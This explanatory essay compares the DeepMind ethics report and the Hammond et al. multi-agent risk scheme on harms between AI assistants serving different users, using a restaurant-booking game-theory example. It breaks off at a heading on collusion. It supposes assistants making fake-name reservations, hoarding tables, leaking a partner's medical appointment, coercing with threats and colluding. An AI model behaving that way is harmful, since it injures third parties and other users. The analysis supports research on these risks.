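# Harms between AI assistants that serve different users: ethics taxonomies compared with miscoordination, conflict and collusion

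## What are harms between assistants, and how can they be classified?

An AI assistant is an AI agent that plans and carries out actions on behalf of a user, in line with that user's expectations. Once many people have assistants, the assistants begin to interact. They schedule meetings, bid against each other for concert tickets, negotiate rent, and share information about their users. These interactions can cause harm even when each assistant does exactly what its user wants. Researchers have classified such harms in several ways, and the choice of classification affects which harms they notice.

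The definition above shortens one in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a report from Google DeepMind and outside co-authors. The full version adds that the assistant converses in natural language and works in one or more domains. It defines an assistant by what its developers intend it to do, so a system that sends an email its user never expected is still an assistant, but a malfunctioning one. Usage elsewhere is looser. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, observes that people use "AI assistant" interchangeably with "chatbot" and "AI agent", and its own broad definition requires only that the system might take actions for the user. The ability to act is the important feature for harms between assistants, because a system that only chats with its user has little occasion to interact with another assistant.

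A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. A third party is anyone who is affected by the dealings between assistants but is not the principal of any assistant involved. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. The user is a principal, and so is a restaurant that takes bookings through its own agent. A couple who walk in and find every table taken are third parties.

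### Neighbouring kinds of failure

An assistant can fail its own user without any other assistant being involved. Tech Policy Press, in *UK laws do not provide effective protection from chatbot harms*, describes a scenario from the Ada Lovelace Institute in which an AI companion gradually reinforces one ideological stance until its user's political views grow more intolerant. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, distinguish such "vertical" problems, where the difficulty is getting a machine to do what its one clear principal intends, from "horizontal" problems, which involve several principals whose preferences all deserve weight.

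Even if every assistant served its user perfectly, the users would still want different things, and their assistants would bring those disagreements into every negotiation. Hammond and colleagues argue that alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, cannot prevent conflict when each agent is aligned with a different actor and those actors' interests diverge.

Several agents can also interfere with each other while working for a single principal. *EAIR* (2026), a study of such risks inside companies, gives the example of two customer-service agents, one for support and one for retaining customers. Each pays out compensation that the rules permit, but together the payments exceed the company's cap. The failure comes from the agents' combined actions, not from an error by either one. But the company set both agents' rules and can change them, while nobody has that authority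 over two assistants whose users are strangers to each other.

To identify harms that belong to the interaction, Hammond and colleagues exclude any risk that could arise "in essentially the same way" with a single AI system. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) draws a similar line around hazards that emerge from interaction, including some that are absent when agents operate alone. This rule can be hard to apply. For example, an assistant that reveals its user's salary to a landlord's assistant might have revealed it just as readily to the landlord. Whether this counts as a harm between assistants depends on how strictly one reads "essentially".

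### Rita, Robert and the restaurant

Gabriel and colleagues open their chapter on cooperation with a case modelled on the game "Bach or Stravinsky". Rita and Robert are meeting for a meal tonight, and each has asked an assistant to find a restaurant. Rita's assistant knows that she loves Japanese food, and Robert's knows that he prefers Italian. Should the assistants exchange preferences and look for fusion cuisine? What if Rita doesn't want Robert to know her preferences? If the town has only a sushi restaurant and a pizza restaurant, should the assistants roll dice, or should the faster one book a split second earlier and insist on its choice?

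Adding numbers to the case of the town with two restaurants makes its structure easier to see. If both people end up at the sushi restaurant, Rita gets 2 and Robert gets 1. If both end up at the pizzeria, she gets 1 and he gets 2. If they end up apart, the evening is spoiled and each gets 0. These numbers are payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* uses "payoff" to mean an outcome's place in a player's ranking, so for now a 2 means only "better than 1", not twice as good. The numbers are also based on the assumption that each assistant wants exactly what its user wants, and they leave out any pleasure in eating one's favourite food alone.

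A Nash equilibrium, or simply an equilibrium, is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Both assistants choosing sushi is an equilibrium. If only Rita's assistant switched to the pizzeria, her payoff would drop from 2 to 0, and if only Robert's switched, his would drop from 1 to 0. Both choosing the pizzeria is an equilibrium for the same reason. The assistants' difficulty is that the payoffs give them no basis for choosing between the two equilibria.

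An outcome is on the Pareto frontier if no other outcome would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Both shared dinners are on it, because switching from one to the other helps one diner at the other's expense. The evening apart is not, because both diners would be better off at either shared dinner. The frontier takes into account changes that people could make together, whereas equilibrium depends only on whether anyone would change course alone.

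Assistants can end up off the frontier without any malice. Suppose they cannot talk, and each picks its own user's favourite with probability 2/3. Because chance is involved, the sizes of the payoffs now matter as well as their order. This too is an equilibrium, because neither assistant can do better by changing its odds. Rita and Robert meet over sushi with probability 2/9, meet over pizza with probability 2/9, and miss each other with probability 5/9. Each gets an average payoff of 2/3, which is less than the 1 that either would get by meeting over the other's favourite. If both assistants instead followed a coin flip that they could both see, Rita and Robert would always meet, and each would average 1.5.

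Changing the payoffs changes the kind of problem. In the table, Rita's payoff comes first.

| Outcome | Mixed-motive: the original case | Common-interest: both prefer sushi | Constant-sum: Robert wants to avoid Rita |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at the sushi restaurant | 2, 1 | 2, 2 | 1, 0 |
| Both at the pizzeria | 1, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Apart | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

In a common-interest setting, all agents rank the possible outcomes identically, but things can still go wrong. If both assistants have settled on the pizzeria, neither gains by leaving alone, although both users would rather have sushi, so the pair is stuck in an equilibrium off the Pareto frontier. The assistants can easily solve this by talking. One announces where it is going and the other follows, and as Hammond and colleagues point out, the first has no reason to lie and the second has no reason to go elsewhere. They also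 warn against confusing identical preferences with symmetric ones. If a single seat is left at the sushi counter and Rita and Robert each want it, their preferences are symmetric, but they rank the outcomes in opposite ways.

The original case is a mixed-motive setting because the agents' interests partly overlap (both users want company) and partly diverge (they prefer different menus). Here an announcement can favor one user over the other, since whichever assistant books first and refuses to change the booking secures the payoff of 2 for its user.

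In a constant-sum setting, one side's gain always equals the other's loss. If Rita hopes to run into Robert and Robert hopes to avoid her, their payoffs add up to 1 whatever happens, so every outcome lies on the frontier and their assistants have no joint gain to miss. Such settings are probably rare. Dafoe and colleagues cite a catalogue of 144 distinct games for two players with two options each, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Adding a third player usually gives two of the three a reason to cooperate, if only against the third. We should therefore expect mixed motives between assistants with different users.

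A collective action problem is a mixed-motive setting in which everyone does better if all cooperate than if all defect, but each can gain a little extra by defecting while the others cooperate. Suppose every assistant in town reserved a table at every restaurant to keep its user's options open. All the users would dine worse than if no assistant did this, but no user would gain if only their own assistant stopped.

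### What goes into a taxonomy of harms

A harm taxonomy sorts harms into named classes so that people can look for them, count them and assign responsibility for them. People who write one have to choose what unit to examine, whose losses to count and what principle to sort by, and they often don't state these choices.

The unit of analysis comes first because it limits which harms can be seen. Suppose Rita and Robert meant to eat together but ended up apart. Someone who inspects only Rita's assistant finds no fault, because it booked the right cuisine at the right hour. Someone who inspects both assistants sees the failure. Someone who watches every assistant in town may also see a rush on the same few tables, which no single pair would reveal. Gabriel and colleagues call the individual assistant an important moral unit of analysis but add that looking at it alone is not sufficient. *Systemic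 Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) starts with the whole system and uses a graphical language to show which agents it contains and how a process unfolds among them. Authority can also define the unit. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across organisational boundaries, groups some of its risk factors under "singular governance". One is delegation between agents, where the receiving agent tends to treat the request as already approved by someone upstream.

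Whose loss counts is partly a moral question. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish the perspective of an individual, who wants to do well in a cooperative setting, from that of a planner, who cares about the welfare of the whole population. Suppose the two friends eat sushi. Robert is worse off than if they had eaten pizza but better off than if he had eaten alone, so even from his perspective, whether he was harmed depends on the baseline. A planner who asks only whether the outcome is on the Pareto frontier would not object, even if Rita's assistant always gets her choice by booking faster. The frontier also depends on whose welfare is included. Two assistants can reach an outcome that is on the frontier for their own principals but leaves a third party worse off, and an analysis that counts only the principals would miss that loss.

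A taxonomy can classify the same missed dinner by its effect (a wasted evening, a slightly cooler friendship), its cause (neither assistant could see the other's choice in time) or the incentives behind it (the users wanted company but disagreed about the food). The effect shows who lost what, and the cause shows an engineer what to repair. The incentives help predict whether the repair will work. A better message channel solves the problem for assistants with identical goals, but it may only let assistants with divergent goals make competing demands faster.

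General catalogues of AI risk tend to mix these principles. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 international experts, puts multi-agent risks into one subdomain and describes them partly by incentives, which can lead to conflict or collusion, and partly by the structure of the system, which can let failures cascade. One anonymous expert doubted that the category stands on its own, calling multi-agent systems "more a catalyst of other risks than particular risk on their own". This objection is strong against a taxonomy that sorts harms by effect, because a secret that leaks between two assistants is already a privacy harm, and a separate heading for multi-agent harms would count it twice. The objection is weaker against a taxonomy that sorts by incentive, because a leak that one assistant coaxed out of another to win a negotiation differs in kind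 from an accidental one, even if the user loses the same secret.

The two taxonomies that cover harms between assistants in most detail have different starting points. The user-centred taxonomy that Gabriel and colleagues wrote in April 2024 starts with one assistant and its user and works outwards to society. They discuss harms between assistants mainly in the chapter on cooperation, considering the effects on users and society. Hammond and colleagues, in a report that the Cooperative AI Foundation published in February 2025, start with the agents' goals. They divide failures into miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, where agents cooperate although they should not. They add seven risk factors, such as private information and feedback loops, that can lead to these failures largely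 regardless of the agents' exact incentives. Edward Hughes and Iason Gabriel helped write both the 2024 chapter on cooperation and the 2025 report, and Hammond and colleagues present their work as a complement to earlier surveys, including the 2024 report.

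## How do ethics reports on AI assistants classify these harms?

The 2024 Google DeepMind report by Gabriel and colleagues devotes one chapter to harms between assistants, chapter 14 on cooperation, which fills eight of about 210 pages. It also discusses these harms in the chapters on value alignment, privacy, access and evaluation, so readers have to piece the classification together from several places. Google DeepMind's announcement of the report described a future in which millions of assistants interact with each other on people's behalf, but the report starts with a single assistant and a single user. After some chapters on the technology, it covers whether an assistant pursues the right goals and how people might misuse it. It then covers the relationship between assistant and user, including manipulation, human-like behaviour, trust and privacy. The last chapters are about society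 and cover cooperation, access, misinformation, the economy, the environment and evaluation.

Gabriel and colleagues call their method "sociotechnical speculative ethics". They study the people and institutions around a system as well as the system itself, and they reason from the available evidence about technology that often doesn't exist yet. Most of their examples of assistants harming each other's users are therefore thought experiments or analogies with older software. They warn that subject experts wrote most of the report and probably left blind spots, and they ask for experiments and the views of affected people to address them. Their categories are best read as informed guesses about where harm will arise.

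### Whose interests an assistant may favour

The report's general test for harm comes from its chapter on value alignment. Gabriel and colleagues look beyond whether an assistant obeys its user and consider four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society. An assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one of them at another's expense. They name six such imbalances, including a developer profiting by manipulating the user and a user gaining the means to dominate other people. They add two cases in which the user or society suffers and nobody benefits.

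This test allows for only one user. Suppose Rita's assistant books the last table at the sushi restaurant while Robert's assistant is still comparing menus. Robert is not the user of Rita's assistant, so he falls under "society", which the authors define to include users and non-users alike, and so does the couple who find the restaurant full. The test thus puts a person whose assistant took part in the negotiation in the same class as strangers who had no assistant there.

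Collective action problems fit the test even less well. If every assistant in town reserves tables at every restaurant and everyone dines worse as a result, each assistant has favoured its user over society, yet all the users are harmed. The classification therefore depends on whether one examines a single assistant's behaviour or the combined effect of all of them.

"Disproportionately" also needs a standard. The authors want it to come from principles that a society reaches through fair deliberation, and they expect these principles to vary with the practice and the place. Until people have agreed on a principle for restaurant bookings, nobody can say whether an assistant that books a table very quickly is misaligned or providing good service.

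The same chapter comes closest to harms between assistants in discussing a prominent standard, that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. Gabriel and colleagues object that this standard doesn't settle "inter-agent conflicts", in which helping one person harms another. An assistant might win its user a scarce opportunity that someone else then loses, or answer honestly and expose another person's secret. Weighing the gain against the loss is hard because they are different kinds of good and their effects unfold over a long time. Strict impartiality may also be the wrong aim, since people want an assistant to take their side to some extent. And some claims, such as privacy, may be rights that shouldn't be weighed against other goods at all. These are good objections, but they all apply even when only one assistant is involved.

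In *Considering the Ethics of AI Assistants*, an interview from the summer of 2024, Hendrix (2024) spoke to two of the report's co-authors, Iason Gabriel and the Edinburgh philosopher Shannon Vallor. Vallor imagined a user who asks for a quiet restaurant for an anniversary dinner. The assistant books a table and then makes 50 more reservations under false names so that the room will be empty. This harms the restaurant and its other customers, and a rule against false names for that one assistant would prevent it. Hendrix then asked whether the restaurant's own bot might push back. Gabriel answered that assistants competing for something as important as a hospital appointment probably need shared protocols that keep the competition beneficial, and that in other areas they need structured cooperation on fair terms, such as taking turns. Unlike the rule against false names, these arrangements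 only work if more than one assistant follows them.

### The five areas of the cooperation chapter

In chapter 14, Gabriel and colleagues separate alignment from what they call the cooperative AI problem, which is how assistants that each serve their own user well can affect dealings between people in ways that benefit both individuals and society. They draw four challenges from the case of Rita and Robert. An assistant has to understand the situation even when the other user's preferences are private. It has to decide what to communicate to the other assistant and to its own user. It may need to commit to a course of action and prove that it has done so. It may also be able to use conventions and institutions to reach a good outcome. People already face the first three challenges when they draft a commercial contract, since each party must understand the other's incentives, put the deal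 into words and bind itself by signing.

Those challenges are mostly about what an assistant must be able to do. The risks are listed separately, in five areas: equality and inequality, commitment, collective action problems, institutional responsibilities, and runaway processes. The authors say the list is not exhaustive and picks out only a few qualitatively different points.

The inequality these reports describe is mainly between people who have an assistant and people who don't. Richer people can pay for the service, and a region with poor connections or no nearby data centre may get a worse one. The same is true of many technologies, but assistants can also divide people through everyday tasks such as scheduling. Suppose people who have assistants find it easier to arrange meetings with each other than with anyone else. Each user then has an in-group of people who are easy to meet and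 an out-group of people who aren't. People already tend to favour those who resemble them, and the convenience strengthens this tendency, which can damage trust and fairness between the groups. The out-group is worse off even though no assistant has acted against it. The telephone also favoured people who owned one, but an assistant can help its user with many more things at once, including groceries, job applications and rent negotiations.

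The authors are hopeful about the remedy because the technology is young enough for governments to legislate for wide access, it takes little training to use, and some evidence suggests that less skilled workers gain the most from it. They also argue that information is non-rival, meaning that one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else, and observe that billionaires and median earners typically use the same search engines. That argument applies poorly to harms between assistants because, although software may be non-rival, two assistants can compete for the same flat or restaurant table. If a landlord gets a better negotiating assistant, the tenant can end up worse off even though the tenant's own assistant works as well as before.

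Commitment means binding oneself to a course of action in a way that others find credible. Gabriel and colleagues expect many companies to offer many versions of assistants, and they fear an arms race over which version can commit fastest and most firmly. They compare this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window forces the other to swerve. Rita's assistant does much the same thing on a small scale when it makes a booking it cannot cancel, which gets Rita her dinner but leaves Robert with fewer options. Over time he may come to trust her less, perhaps without either of them realising that an assistant caused the trouble. The damage may be slight between friends. They worry more about two elected representatives who are dividing public money between education and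 social care and leave the details to their assistants.

They think commitment can also be useful, because software can make promises that people can't. They cite the game-theory idea of a program equilibrium, in which each side hands its decision to a program that the other side's program can read. Each program can then contain a rule such as "cooperate if the other program contains this same rule, and otherwise don't". Neither side gains by cheating, because the other program would detect it in advance. They also hope that assistants could search through far more possible agreements than human negotiators can, on matters such as trade or carbon credits, and that automated contracts could then enforce the result. These hopes are reasonable, but verifiable commitments also make threats more effective, because the other side can check that a threat will be carried out.

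Developers can address some collective action problems by building the law into every assistant as a constraint. For example, everyone would like shops to exist, but any one customer would gain by not paying, which the law forbids. Gabriel and colleagues add that a regulator or the industry would have to punish violations, since otherwise a company could attract customers by letting its assistants cheat for them. For other problems, nobody could list the constraints in advance, because the right answer depends on what other people are doing and changes as they change. Examples are how quickly each country should give up polluting energy, and whether someone should buy a ticket for the neighbourhood fireworks if the view from the street is good.

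People often hold back in such cases because of social norms or concern for their reputation. Someone who wanted to reserve a table at ten restaurants would have to deal with ten sets of staff and might feel embarrassed. An assistant removes both the effort and the embarrassment. The authors therefore think assistants could make collective action problems worse. Many users would gain a powerful way to act on self-interest without the usual restraints, and they would be among those harmed.

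One of their examples, software that buys up tickets and resells them, benefits resellers at fans' expense, which isn't quite a collective action problem. It becomes one only when ordinary fans use bots too, because everyone else does, and all of them pay for software that gets nobody closer to the front of the queue. The opportunities are better examples of collective action problems. Users could volunteer information so that their assistants can spread cars across a city's roads, or run household appliances when green electricity is plentiful. Assistants might also mediate between people trying to fund something together or reach political agreement. Many such efforts need a critical mass of participants to work, and assistants could help people form the loose social ties that get them started.

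The area called institutional responsibilities is more a way of managing harm than a type of harm. The report describes the introduction of assistants as a "wicked problem", meaning one whose solution nobody can foresee, so people have to try things, collect data and try again. The underlying harm is damage to the conventions and institutions that keep society stable, for example through misinformation that generative AI might add to the 2024 US presidential election. The opportunity is to build a framework for managing general-purpose AI. It would start from scepticism about developers' safety claims before release, because no laboratory can reproduce the effects of assistants on a whole society, and then measure those effects, with special attention to people who don't use assistants. Regulators might also need the power to make developers withdraw an assistant, much as aviation manufacturers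 must recall a faulty product.

Trial and error faces the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easy to change while it is new but hard to change by the time people know its effects. Gabriel and colleagues answer that society should be especially careful and deliberate in its experiments. Vallor took a stricter line when speaking with Hendrix. She accepted that people could work things out as they go where the stakes are low, but thought it would be irresponsible to wait and see what happens with the power grid, healthcare or financial markets. Her distinction is a useful addition to the chapter, which doesn't say where experiments on the public should stop.

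The last of the five areas is runaway processes, in which a feedback loop makes a process speed itself up. The report's first example is the 2010 flash crash in US stocks, and it also gives two older ones. Peahens prefer mates with showy tails, and this preference affects which tails evolution favours, so tails keep growing. When programs compete for a computer's memory, the machine may spend so much effort swapping data that every program runs more slowly, which prolongs the competition. Assistants, their users, other people and other algorithms form a system complex enough for such loops to appear unexpectedly. The losses could spread through the economy or government institutions to people who had no part in the original dealings.

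Gabriel and colleagues want circuit breakers that let society pause such a loop. A further reason they give is that cooperation may be hysteretic. A small change in conditions can tip a group from cooperating into defecting, and reversing that change may not be enough to restore cooperation. For example, diners who have learnt to hoard reservations may keep hoarding after the town's restaurants add more tables. But feedback can also help. Assistants might speed up the discovery of new ideas, and developers could add those ideas to the training data of later assistants, which might then find more.

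The five areas are different kinds of things. Inequality is an effect, commitment is an ability, a collective action problem is a pattern of incentives, runaway processes are patterns over time, and institutional responsibilities are jobs for governments and developers. The large parts of the report sort harms by whom they affect, but within the cooperation chapter the authors mostly describe mechanisms. The areas also overlap. For example, if assistants race to make bookings earlier and earlier, they have a commitment problem that may become a runaway process, and the people with the slowest assistants lose most.

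None of the five areas is collusion. The chapter presents cooperation as something to promote, provided it benefits society, including people who have no assistant. It has no name for cases where assistants cooperate well without meeting this condition. The closest it comes is the in-group effect, but there outsiders lose because of a convenience, without any agreement among the assistants.

### Optimisation and dynamics

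The chapter closes with a contrast that explains why its authors think alignment isn't enough. They say that one can "caricature" user alignment as constrained optimisation. The assistant chooses, from a permitted set *C*, the action *a* that maximises *U*(*a*), which measures how well the action serves the user's goals. Society's values determine *C*, which developers define directly or have the assistant learn from human feedback.

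Cooperation is a dynamical system, so we study how a whole population changes over time. The benefit to user *i* now depends on what all *n* assistants do, so we write it as *U*<sub>*i*</sub>(*a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *a*<sub>*n*</sub>). When one assistant changes its behaviour, it may change what is best for the others. The main question is whether and where the population settles, and whether that outcome is good.

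The town with too many reservations can illustrate the difference. Suppose each assistant holds one spare table as a precaution, plus an average of half a table for every spare table the average user held last week. If *h* is last week's average number of spare tables per user, this week's average is 1 + 0.5*h*. Starting from zero, the average goes to 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and settles at 2. If the assistants react more strongly, so that this week's average is 1 + 1.2*h*, it goes to 1, 2.2 and 3.64, and keeps rising until no tables are left to reserve.

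In both towns, every assistant does its best for its user and obeys every rule. An inspector who checks one assistant against its goal and constraints will approve of it in either town. The inspector might discover whether the assistant reacts with a strength of 0.5 or 1.2, but would have no reason to care about the difference without a model of the whole town.

The remedy also draws on both ways of thinking. A limit of one spare table per user, written into every assistant's constraints, would stop the growth in either town. But only someone who had studied the town would know the limit was necessary, and a company that adopted it alone might lose customers. Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that such studies cost more than tests of one assistant with one user, but they still want researchers to give cooperation the same priority as user alignment.

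### Privacy, access and evaluation

An assistant can hardly negotiate without disclosing something about its user, and the report covers this in its chapter on privacy. Gabriel and colleagues use the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity. In her account, whether information may be shared depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns and what norms apply in that setting. For example, a medical team may see an employee's medical history, but the employee's co-workers may not.

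Assistants can share too much or too little personal information. In the report's example of oversharing, two assistants are choosing a restaurant, and one explains that it must be within walking distance of the sexual health clinic where its user's partner has an appointment. Undersharing means withholding information that would do good, for instance if a user collapses and the assistant contacts the emergency services but leaves out the user's location and medical history. Assistants can also infer sensitive facts, such as a person's sexual orientation or financial standing. The report raises the question of whether assistants may pass on such inferences and, if so, how they should mark them as inferences. This matters between assistants because, if one passes on a guess about a tenant's income as fact, the other may base an entire negotiation on it.

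A separate chapter on access covers three situations. Some people have no assistant while others benefit from one, as when an assistant helps only some applicants write better college essays. Some people have an inferior assistant, perhaps because they can't afford the paid version or because it doesn't understand their accent. And some people have access only to an assistant that actively harms them or others. The victims may not find out. A rejected job applicant, for example, can't easily tell whether the employer preferred someone else or the assistant handled the application badly.

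Gabriel and colleagues describe access as a kind of social relationship, but these three situations mostly concern how well an assistant works for the person who uses it. How well it works compared with other people's assistants also matters. A slow assistant is only a nuisance to someone looking for a recipe, but someone looking for a flat can lose it to a person with a faster assistant. The chapter touches on this when it mentions the bots that people already use on eBay and Ticketmaster, where someone without a bot may not be able to buy at all.

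The evaluation chapter has a more serious gap for this subject. The authors propose to test what an assistant can do, how it affects a person who interacts with it, and what it does to broader systems such as the economy or the environment. A failure between two assistants has no obvious place in these three layers, because it can't be seen in either assistant alone, involves no conversation between a person and a machine, and may be too small for an economic analysis to detect. The authors also omit the cooperation chapter from their list of chapters whose harms may be observable only in broader systems, though this may be an oversight.

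The division of responsibility for testing widens this gap. The authors give developers of AI systems the main responsibility for testing capabilities, and product developers a special responsibility for tests with users. They consider public bodies and other outside stakeholders best placed to study broader systems. All of these groups share responsibility for the whole, but none is specifically assigned to test how two companies' assistants bargain with each other. The authors do mention an experiment that comes fairly close, in which researchers described classic game-theory situations to language models, asked what they would do, and compared the answers with human behaviour. Such a test can show whether a model tends to choose cooperation in written scenarios, but not whether two assistants will manage to coordinate, for example by choosing the same restaurant.

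### From five areas to one line

The closing chapter of the 2024 report summarises the earlier chapters as a list of 20 risks: five about alignment, safety and misuse, eight about the relationship between assistant and user, and seven about society. Only one of the 20 is mainly about interactions between assistants. Gabriel and colleagues describe it as the risk that assistants encounter coordination problems that lead to "suboptimal social outcomes", and they explain it with three mechanisms from the cooperation chapter: collective action problems, commitments that put pressure on others, and feedback loops.

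In February 2026 the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks from published frameworks, summarised the report by Gabriel and colleagues. The summary lists the same 20 risks in the same three groups, with each risk shortened to one line.

| Subject in the chapters | Place in the closing list of 20 risks | What the repository's summary keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | A mechanism under coordination problems | The heading only |
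| Collective action problems | A mechanism under coordination problems | The heading only |
| Runaway processes | A mechanism under coordination problems | The heading only |
| Equality and inequality | A separate risk of deeper technological inequality | A separate entry |
| Institutional responsibilities | No risk, but related advice among the recommendations | No entry |
| Disclosure between assistants | Part of the risk to user privacy | An entry on user privacy |

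Most of the compression was already in the paper, not introduced by the repository. Still, a reader who sees only the line about coordination problems would not guess that it includes coercion. In ordinary English, two people with a coordination problem are trying to do the same thing and failing. When an assistant forces Robert to accept Rita's choice, the problem is different and needs a different remedy.

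The closing chapter also changes the wording in two ways that matter. First, the list there refers to "user privacy" and "user data". This leaves out the partner with the clinic appointment, who suffers most in the authors' example but is not the user of the assistant that discloses the secret. Second, in describing the risk from commitments, the authors use "third party" for anyone an assistant may put under pressure, including other assistants. By that usage, Robert's assistant would be a third party to its own negotiation, and there would be no separate term for the couple whom the restaurant turns away.

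*The AI risk repository* (2024) describes a database of 1,725 risks, of which its compilers sorted 1,506 (87%) into seven domains and 24 subdomains. They placed multi-agent risks in the domain of AI system safety, failures and limitations, next to misalignment and lack of robustness. The 2024 ethics report instead lists coordination problems as an effect on society, next to job losses and environmental damage. This difference may influence who takes up the problem, since engineers are more likely to look in a list of safety failures and economists in a list of social effects. The repository's domains can overlap, so a single incident could also count as a privacy harm or an effect of inequality, which makes it harder to count how many harms arise between assistants.

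The summary almost entirely omits the opportunities, which make up the other half of the cooperation chapter. It also condenses the recommendations, although it mentions the report's finding that existing tests neglect multi-agent effects. In the full recommendations, Gabriel and colleagues call for research on how assistants with different users affect one another and on how to prevent coordination failures, with measurements revised as the technology develops. They also want developers to work with a broad range of people on privacy norms for exchanges between assistants. They call coordination between different users' assistants a neglected research topic, which helps explain why they recommend studying it and don't yet propose detailed rules.

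### Assistants and the law of England and Wales

British work on AI assistants has approached the harms through the law. The Ada Lovelace Institute planned its research project on assistants, *How can (A)I help?*, to identify everyone involved from design to deployment, explore public attitudes and find gaps in regulation. Its legal study appeared in December 2025. According to MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds* (2025), the study drew on legal analysis by the firm AWO and found no legislation that covers advanced assistants. *Advanced AI Assistants*, a commentary by the law firm Wiggin, quotes the study's conclusion that the law of England and Wales gives "insufficient protection" against harms that assistants are likely to cause.

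The study examines whether existing law would protect the people harmed in four scenarios. Tech Policy Press reports that it found significant gaps in all four, and that even where some law applied, it fit poorly. The harms include lost income, lost access to entitlements and political manipulation. In the scenario where an AI companion makes its user more intolerant, the harm spreads from that user to public opinion without involving a second assistant. The 2024 report also describes harm spreading from the user to society.

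Sorting harms by legal protection has an advantage over the 2024 report's approach because it forces one to ask whom the victim could hold responsible. The answer varies widely among harms between assistants. The partner whose clinic appointment became a bargaining point can identify the assistant that disclosed it and the person using that assistant. Robert would find it harder to complain that Rita's assistant booked first, because booking first is normally lawful. In the town where assistants have reserved all the tables, a couple looking for dinner would have to complain about thousands of users, each holding a few reservations that the restaurants willingly accepted.

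## How does the scheme of miscoordination, conflict and collusion work?

In the town where assistants have reserved all the tables, Hammond and colleagues would start with the assistants, whereas a lawyer would start with the couple looking for dinner. For any group of agents, they ask whether we want the agents to cooperate or compete, and whether the agents' objectives are identical, partly overlapping or completely opposed. The answers determine whether to look for miscoordination, conflict or collusion. A separate list of seven risk factors describes the mechanisms that can lead to these failures.

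The scheme is narrower in scope than the 2024 ethics report. The authors take a technical perspective, concentrate on advanced and increasingly autonomous agents, and almost entirely leave out the benefits that groups of agents might bring. They try to support each risk with a historical event, a published result or an experiment of their own. Much of this evidence is indirect. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's February 2025 summary, *New Report*, most of the dynamics in question had not yet emerged.

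### From two questions to three failures

We usually want cooperation when many diners share a limited supply of tables, and competition when several restaurants quote prices to the same diner. If agents cooperate where we want them to compete, the failure is collusion, whatever their objectives. Where we want cooperation, agents with identical objectives can miscoordinate, and agents with overlapping objectives can end up in conflict. The scheme has no failure category for agents with completely opposed objectives.

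They leave this case out because one side's gain in a constant-sum setting is always another's loss, so there is no agreement that would benefit everyone for the agents to miss. Smaller groups can still cooperate, as Lewis Hammond pointed out in a talk in December 2023, when Hammond and colleagues were still drafting the report. Suppose three neighbours' assistants divide 12 parking permits by majority vote. Two assistants can agree to take six each for their users and leave the third neighbour with none. Anyone who objects to this cooperation can call it collusion.

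The whole classification depends on a value judgement about whether cooperation is desirable. The scheme refers to "the intended behaviour of the system" but doesn't specify whose intentions count. A restaurant owner and a diner could easily disagree about whether the restaurants' pricing agents should cooperate.

### Miscoordination

Agents miscoordinate when they have "a mutual and clear objective" but cannot align their behaviour to achieve it. Because they all rank the outcomes identically, there is a best outcome for everyone, and their failure can be measured by how far short of it they fell. Their preferences must be identical, not merely symmetric. Even teammates rarely meet this requirement fully, since each may want to score the winning point.

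Hammond and colleagues expect common-interest settings to arise mostly when one principal deploys several agents. But they also allow for miscoordination between agents whose objectives are only approximately the same, or that have a substantial interest in common. Two self-driving cars with different owners have such an interest, because a collision would harm each owner far more than a risky overtaking manoeuvre could benefit them. Hammond and colleagues set no threshold for "approximately", so it takes some judgement to apply the term "miscoordination" to assistants with different users.

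Agents that perform well alone can still miscoordinate. In a constant-sum game between two players, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a certain payoff whatever the opponent does, so a developer can perfect an agent in isolation. Common-interest settings offer no such guarantee. For example, driving on the left works well only if everyone else does it too. The paper's own experiment with models that had learnt two countries' driving rules illustrates this failure to coordinate. Agents may also struggle to learn from failure, because they can't tell whose action caused it.

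Better communication solves many of these problems, so the authors expect miscoordination to decline as AI improves. It should persist mainly where agents have to decide in a split second, or where communicating would take substantial resources or reveal private information. They are less optimistic about conflict and collusion, where the agents' objectives work against the outcome we want and more capable agents may pursue those objectives more effectively.

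### Conflict

Conflict is any outcome of a mixed-motive setting that lies off the Pareto frontier. The definition covers wars and lawsuits, as well as overfished lakes and countries that compete to weaken their regulations, even if nobody involved feels hostility. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that people often use the word more narrowly, but they preferred it to "cooperation failure" to avoid confusion with miscoordination.

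However, their definition of conflict is narrower than everyday usage in one respect, because it covers waste but not how the parties divide what they gain. Suppose a landlord would accept a rent of £800 or more and a tenant would pay up to £1,000. Every rent in that range is on the frontier, because changing it helps one side and hurts the other. If the landlord's assistant pressures the tenant's assistant into agreeing to £999, there is no conflict in this sense, although the tenant might well call it one. If the assistants break off talks, there is a conflict, since both users would have preferred a deal at £900. There is also a conflict if they agree on £900 after each side has spent £50 on legal advice, because they could have had the same rent without the expense.

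AI could help people avoid such waste, as Gabriel and colleagues hope, but the selfish incentives behind a conflict also encourage people to use AI to get ahead. Assistants could, for example, keep moving their users' savings to whichever bank pays the most interest. Banks rely on customers not bothering to switch, so assistants that make switching effortless might cause a run that hurts depositors as a group. The authors also worry about coercion, such as threats to reveal a user's secrets or to disable the user's assistant.

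### Collusion

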